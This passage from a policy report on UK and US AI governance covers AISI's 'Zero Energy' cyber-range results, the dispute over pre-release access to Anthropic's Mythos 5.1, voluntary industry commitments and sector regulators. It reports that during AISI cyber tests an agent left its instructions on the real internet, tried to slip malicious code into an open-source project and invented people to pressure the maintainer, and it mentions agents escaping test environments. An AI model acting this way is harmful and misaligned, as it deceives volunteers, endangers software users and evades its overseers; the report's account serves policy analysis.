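The December 2026 test dealt with part of that problem by making the network harder. "Zero Energy" had stronger security than The Last Ones and no route in that the designers had planted on purpose, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI tried three OpenAI models on it, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts:

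| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed attempts; an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 attempts |

Chance does not plausibly explain the gap here between the old model and the new ones. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but its true success rate might still be below 100%, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would get twelve out of twelve about 5% of the time. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median cost was $168.

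AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, had no security team defending the network, and made a setup error that gave the models a head start. Someone using the publicly available version to attack a company therefore could not expect the same result. But it is fair to assume there are no safeguards when considering the risk that weights are stolen or that open models catch up. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre took the result seriously enough to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now.

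Testing models like these carries risks. During cyber tests at the AI Security Institute (AISI), agents acted outside their instructions on the real internet, which testers had deliberately let them use. In the most serious case AISI describes, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI deserves credit for publishing this, though it is a little uncomfortable that an unpaid volunteer may have been the last safeguard in a government safety test.

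### The model Anthropic held back

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American bodies had received it (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Anthropic did not explain why. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with the company, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The news raised fears in Britain that the US government would become the only one reviewing frontier models (Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026)).

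A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's cyber office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. A senior American official said that the developers were American and that Washington had followed the same policy with "every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access.

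So American policy did limit sharing with Britain, at least for a time. It is less certain that the White House's request caused the decision on Mythos 5.1, because public accounts do not include the date when it was first made. The claim about "every new frontier model" is also hard to reconcile with AISI's work in June, when it helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch. American officials were also testing the safeguards, so they may have tested them first, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

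The request had no evident legal force, but it didn't need any because the same government had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market three months earlier.

The administration dropped the request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported this on 12 October, citing the Telegraph, and Narayan confirmed the same day that AISI would keep its early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had lobbied for the change. Asked whether the change would last, he said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

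Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1, it lasted 40 days. If the length of tasks that models can finish doubles every 4.7 months, as gentic.news reports, it grows by about a fifth in 40 days (2^(1.3/4.7) ≈ 1.2). An interruption of that length is not a disaster, but it could cause an institute meant to warn ministers early to miss an important release.

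MPs had trouble getting answers about any of this. On 7 September, the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then offered a date during a recess, when members would be away. De Zoete publicly acknowledged that AISI lacked access to Anthropic's model, and the institute gave evidence on 13 October, the day after Narayan announced that access would continue. The committee, by then the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, was not reassured, and its November report listed the lack of any legal power to obtain models as one of ten gaps in British policy.

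By 3 December the government was telling Parliament that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament's *USA* (2026)). It did not say whether AISI tests all such models.

### Have companies kept their promises?

Companies have promised governments several things, including access for testers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) uses a detailed marking scheme to score 16 companies on the eight promises of 2023, based on what they had disclosed publicly. The 16 were the original fifteen plus Apple, which joined in 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

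A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protects its weights. The company may still protect them, and it has reasonable grounds for keeping the details of its security private. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot check the promises than that companies have broken them. That distinction matters less to the public than it might seem, because people can't criticise a company for breaking a promise if they can't tell that it has.

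By December 2025, twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, and twelve had met the simplest test of compliance by publishing a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored those twelve documents between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Few of the companies had put a number on how much risk they would accept or said clearly what would make them pause development, even though setting thresholds was the core of the Seoul text.

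These criteria are much stricter than anything the companies agreed to, so a score of 35% doesn't mean a company broke 65% of its commitments. A fairer benchmark may be 52%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on each criterion. Most companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying their competitors.

Disputes over individual releases are harder to settle. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and not publishing details of its safety tests until weeks later. Google said it was honouring its promises, and no outside body had the job of deciding who was right.

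Governments have kept asking for more promises of this kind. In October 2026 the White House and leading developers released another voluntary document, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but notes that other questions remain open. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns of a decade of voluntary commitments with no enforceable accountability. The scores above support that warning, unless the new promises include a way to check them.

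### Has a test ever changed a release?

The clearest evidence concerns safeguards. Before deploying Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its "constitutional classifiers", which detect and block attempts to misuse a model. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic says their findings helped it strengthen those defences. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, according to an official annual report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. If developers fixed even half of them, the released products were safer as a result.

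Still, all of this evidence comes from organisations that benefit from saying the tests work, because it makes Anthropic look responsible and AISI look useful. It also does not show what would have happened without the institutes. Companies employ their own testers and hire private ones, and either might have found the same flaws a few weeks later.

None of these accounts describes a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of what AISI or CAISI found. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview when AISI published its results. OpenAI had released both Astra models before the Zero Energy report came out, and AISI concluded that the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for their cyber risk. In late November the Conservative MP David Reed asked ministers about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The reply mentioned AISI's work but did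 not comment on the pause, so it does not show whether either institute's findings led to it.

The strongest case of an evaluation affecting a release was in June 2026, when Howard Lutnick cited one when he lifted the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The evaluation mattered because Lutnick had the power to keep the models off the market.

Tests can also be useful without changing a release. In April, Narayan called Mythos "the most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber", as the Bank of England and the Treasury prepared to discuss the threat to finance (City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*). Without AISI, ministers would have had only the assessment of Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the model.

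The institutes could easily produce better evidence. For each model, an institute could publish when it got access, how many serious flaws it reported, how many of those the developer fixed before launch, and whether it retested the fixes. Publishing this information after a delay of a few months would not help attackers.

### Trust or power?

The argument for not giving the institutes enforcement powers is that developers will show them more than they would show a regulator. A company can ask testers to break an unfinished safeguard, knowing that the testers can't fine the company for what they find. Anthropic did this at several stages of development. A regulator might see only the finished product and have to deal with the company's lawyers. Early access also helps AISI to hire, because good researchers want to work on unreleased models.

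The events of September weakened this argument, though perhaps less than it first appears. AISI had stayed out of regulation and done everything the voluntary approach requires, but it still lost access because of a decision made in Washington. A British law might not have helped either. If Parliament had made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, the condition would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. If Britain had directly ordered Anthropic to hand the model over, the company would have had to choose between two governments, and it would probably have obeyed the American one, which could shut it down.

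The committee's other objection to voluntary testing, which is harder to answer, is that a developer can at present release a model even if AISI concludes it is too dangerous. Testing therefore has the least effect when the two sides disagree, which is when it matters most. Supporters can reply that no company would want to explain after a disaster why it had ignored a government warning. That prospect would deter a careful company more than one that was falling behind its competitors and sincerely thought the government was wrong.

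Testing and enforcement can be done by separate bodies. In American aviation, NASA collects pilots' confidential reports of mistakes so that pilots do not have to report them to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can take away their licences. Reporting gives pilots some protection from penalties, but not if the event was an accident or a crime. AISI could similarly keep testing in confidence and refer a case to ministers or a separate regulator only when it found a danger above some agreed level and the developer refused to act. Companies would be a little more guarded than they are now. Somebody would also have to set that level, which tests on a cyber range cannot determine. Zero Energy showed that two models could take over a hardened network for the price of a hotel room, but neither AISI nor any law specifies whether that is too dangerous.

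## Did attention to frontier models displace sector-specific regulation?

Attention to frontier models mostly did not displace sector-specific regulation. After 2023, regulators responsible for medical devices, consumer protection and personal data kept working on AI in both countries, and some of them ended up investigating frontier developers. Sector-specific regulation did weaken in the US in 2025, but the Trump administration was weakening frontier rules at the same time. If attention to frontier models had been holding back sector-specific regulation, that regulation should have recovered when the attention faded.

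### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most are for radiology, cardiology or neurology. Manufacturers usually get them onto the market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" in purpose, technology and performance to a device already on sale.

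This system is designed for devices that change little after the FDA assesses them, but developers often want to retrain AI software on new data. In 2022 Congress therefore authorised "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes in advance what it will change and how it will test each change. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025.

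Generative AI is harder to fit in because a chatbot that can discuss almost any symptom has no obvious equivalent already on sale. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI devices. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds of comments by November. The FDA also made AI one of its priorities for new guidance in fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

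The FDA has been active on AI, but it has also loosened some of its policies. The Congressional Research Service calls the FDA's recent guidance on wellness products and software that advises clinicians "somewhat deregulatory". Congress also ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices once patients are using them.

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened the AI Airlock in 2024, a scheme in which companies try out AI devices under its supervision before seeking approval. Since June 2025, manufacturers of all medical devices, including AI diagnostic tools, have been legally required to monitor their products more closely after sale and report serious incidents sooner. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to recommend a framework for AI in healthcare during 2026. Developers of frontier models,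 by contrast, still have no general duty to tell the British government when an agent escapes.

### Consumer protection and data protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, and obtained an order barring the company from offering such a service. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, saying that a tool's potential for misuse was not enough to condemn it (Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025)). Trump's AI Action Plan had required the agency to review its past orders for undue burdens on AI, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the Rytr decision as the first result of that review.

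In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which companies could break consumer law by training chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers. It said that complying with a Colorado law against AI discrimination could also be illegal, as Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told the agency to drop the proposal and return to protecting consumers. The FTC's goals had changed for reasons unrelated to frontier safety.

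Ordinary cases continued. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over allegations that they deceived customers about an "active listening" marketing service supposedly powered by AI.

That summer the agency also opened an investigation into possible dangers to consumers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, and confirmed it on 30 September (CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). The investigation reportedly covers agents that operated outside their test environments, and includes METR, the non-profit that had helped examine OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had dissented from the original Rytr order. He still opposed new AI laws, but argued that companies are responsible for what their agents do.

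Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, adds that the FTC can enforce public commitments like those AI developers made at the White House that week. A company that promises outside testing but does not carry it out may be deceiving its customers. This could give the more specific voluntary commitments legal force without a new statute.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has also applied existing law to frontier models. In October 2023, a few weeks before the Bletchley summit, it issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap over My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The ICO thought Snap had not properly assessed the risks to children's privacy. It closed the case in May 2024 after Snap carried out a fuller assessment. In February 2026, it opened investigations into X and the frontier developer xAI after people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of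 others.

Parliament changed data protection law in between. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives companies more freedom to let computers make significant decisions about people, provided that those people can challenge a decision and have a human review it. The Act also made it a crime to create, or ask someone to create, a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. Labour's manifesto had promised both a ban on such deepfakes and a frontier law, as Ritchie and colleagues note. Labour kept its promise to address this present harm but has not passed the frontier law, which was meant to address future catastrophe.

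### Money, staff and powers

The figures below are rough and mostly date from around 2024. They cover all of each regulator's work, because the regulators do not publish comparable totals for AI alone.

| Body | Annual money | Staff | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | About $7 billion | Nearly 20,000 before cuts in 2025 | Can keep an unsafe device off the market |
| FTC | About $425 million | About 1,300 | Can demand documents and seek binding orders |
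| ICO | Roughly £80 million | About 1,000 | Can demand information, stop the use of personal data and impose fines |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million to set it up | – | None over developers |
| AISI | £66 million | More than 100 technical staff | None over developers |

The US figures give little support to the idea of displacement. The FTC's budget was more than forty times what Congress allowed for setting up the testing institute, so abolishing the institute would hardly have changed what the FTC could do. The health department's 2025 plan to cut about 3,500 FDA jobs matters far more, and it was part of a general reduction in the federal workforce. The AI Now Institute also points to the loss of staff who enforced existing laws against large companies and to Trump's dismissal of Democratic FTC commissioners.

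The critics have a better case in Britain. The £10 million that ministers gave regulators for AI expertise in February 2024 is about 15% of what AISI now spends in a year. AISI's budget is not much smaller than that of the ICO, which enforces data protection across the whole economy. A 2022 Alan Turing Institute study, cited by Ritchie and colleagues, had already found that regulators had too little AI expertise, poor coordination and limited resources. Ministers could have shared the new money more evenly, though it's impossible to know whether they would have spent it on regulators without AISI.

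AISI has no powers over developers, whereas the ICO can fine them up to 4% of their worldwide turnover for breaking data protection law.

### The rest of Executive Order 14110

Biden's 2023 order had eight main policy sections. The reporting duties for frontier developers took up one of the eight subsections on safety and security. Four other sections covered workers, civil rights, privacy, and the protection of consumers, patients, passengers and students. The remaining three covered innovation, the government's own use of AI, and foreign policy.

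| Subject | What Biden told agencies to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Advise employers on protecting workers, and federal contractors on avoiding discrimination in hiring | The Labor Department published advice in 2024. In January 2025 Trump revoked a 1965 order on which much of the contractor guidance relied |
| Housing | Explain how fair housing law applies to tenant screening and online advertising | The housing department published guidance in May 2024. The Fair Housing Act itself did not depend on Biden's order |
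| Health | Write a plan for AI in healthcare and set up a programme to track clinical errors | The health department published its plan ten days before Trump revoked the order |
| Government use | Set minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety | The White House budget office issued them in March 2024 and replaced them in April 2025 |

Most of these instructions led to advice, which later officials could withdraw or ignore without making a new rule. But the underlying laws mostly remained in force. An American landlord whose screening software discriminates by race can break the Fair Housing Act whether or not the government has published guidance about software.

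The AI Now Institute, which is usually critical of policy on AI safety, calls Biden's order and the rules for government use "bright spots", because agencies could hold AI companies to account when buying from them. It thinks Trump's replacements mainly speed up purchases and do little to impose accountability. That is a bit harsh, since the 2025 rules still tell agencies to test "high-impact" systems before using them and to provide human oversight, though agencies can waive these requirements.

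Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is poor evidence that concern about frontier risk displaced concern about ordinary harms, because it gave ordinary harms much more space. Combining both in one document did allow Trump to revoke everything at once. Republicans' main complaint was that the order imposed left-wing ideas on AI, so its civil rights sections may have endangered the frontier reporting duties more than those duties endangered the civil rights sections.

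### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

The AI Now Institute argues that in 2023 fears for human survival often overshadowed a long list of existing harms, and drew attention away from enforcing the laws that already covered them. It also argues that this suited large companies, because governments mostly responded with voluntary measures that relied on the industry's expertise. The institute quotes a speech that Kamala Harris, then vice president, gave in London during the Bletchley summit. She said that extinction was a profound threat, but that AI was already causing harms which "to many people, also feel existential".

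*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes an editorial in the journal *Nature* that told readers to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that fear of extinction reflects the priorities of rich countries, while people in poorer ones are already suffering from misinformation.

Critics claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment and makes technology executives more prominent, and that these effects distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out and questions the steps this argument needs: each effect must have happened, talk of extinction must have caused it, and it must have distracted people from present harms. A simpler explanation for the investment is that ChatGPT attracted it and the growth of AI then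 made people worry. The paper finds the claim about executives more plausible, because executives who oppose regulation while offering to regulate themselves could well draw attention away from present harms.

A common reply is that people can care about both. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, whose author used to help run a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, asks why anyone should have to choose. This is right in principle, but governments have to choose how to use money, staff and parliamentary time. Breese describes British legislators in 2026 as caught between preventing future catastrophe and addressing harms such as a false AI-generated intelligence report that could have led to a military conflict.

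Regulation of frontier models and sector-specific regulation can sometimes support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms to politics and society can make other catastrophes more likely. If AI-generated misinformation made people distrust health officials, for example, a later pandemic could be worse. A duty to report incidents could also help with both, since an AI agent that broke into a hospital's network would harm patients now and give the government evidence about loss of control. The overlap is limited, though. Testing whether a model can hack a company doesn't show whether a bank's AI treats loan applicants fairly.

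### What the survey experiments found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people worry less about present problems. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

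One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. A second read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not affect the answers. They then asked participants to rate what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how large the impact would be.

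Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In every group in the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so even if the headlines had no effect, three or four false positives would be expected at the usual 5% threshold. After correction for the number of tests, the result narrowly missed that threshold (*p* = 0.051).

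The third experiment found a small change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance. Its *p*-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so an average fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely. But the experiment included no Britons, so it would have missed the effect if the headlines affected only British readers.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that each worry about extinction replaces a worry about bias or jobs. They do not test the effect of months of news coverage, however, and they measure public opinion rather than government priorities. A minister might spend most of a budget on frontier testing even if voters cared more about fraud. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of catastrophe affects funding, expertise and regulators'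 attention.

### Replacement, addition or separate tracks?

In the US, frontier and sector-specific regulation mostly developed separately. Both expanded under Biden and weakened in 2025, because the new administration disliked regulation in general and civil rights rules in particular. The frontier controls of June 2026 came from security and trade officials, while the FDA continued working out how to assess chatbots. The two kinds of regulation began to overlap that summer, when the FTC used ordinary consumer law to investigate frontier developers.

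In Britain, attention to frontier models seems to have added to sector-specific regulation rather than displaced it. The MHRA, the ICO and the other regulators kept their roles when AISI was created, and Parliament passed laws on some present harms but none on frontier models. The additions were uneven, since most of the new money went to testing and the 2023 plan to make regulators consider the government's AI principles did not become law. Distraction may have contributed to that, but ministers were reluctant to put those principles into law before they took much interest in frontier models, and they have been just as reluctant to legislate on frontier models since.
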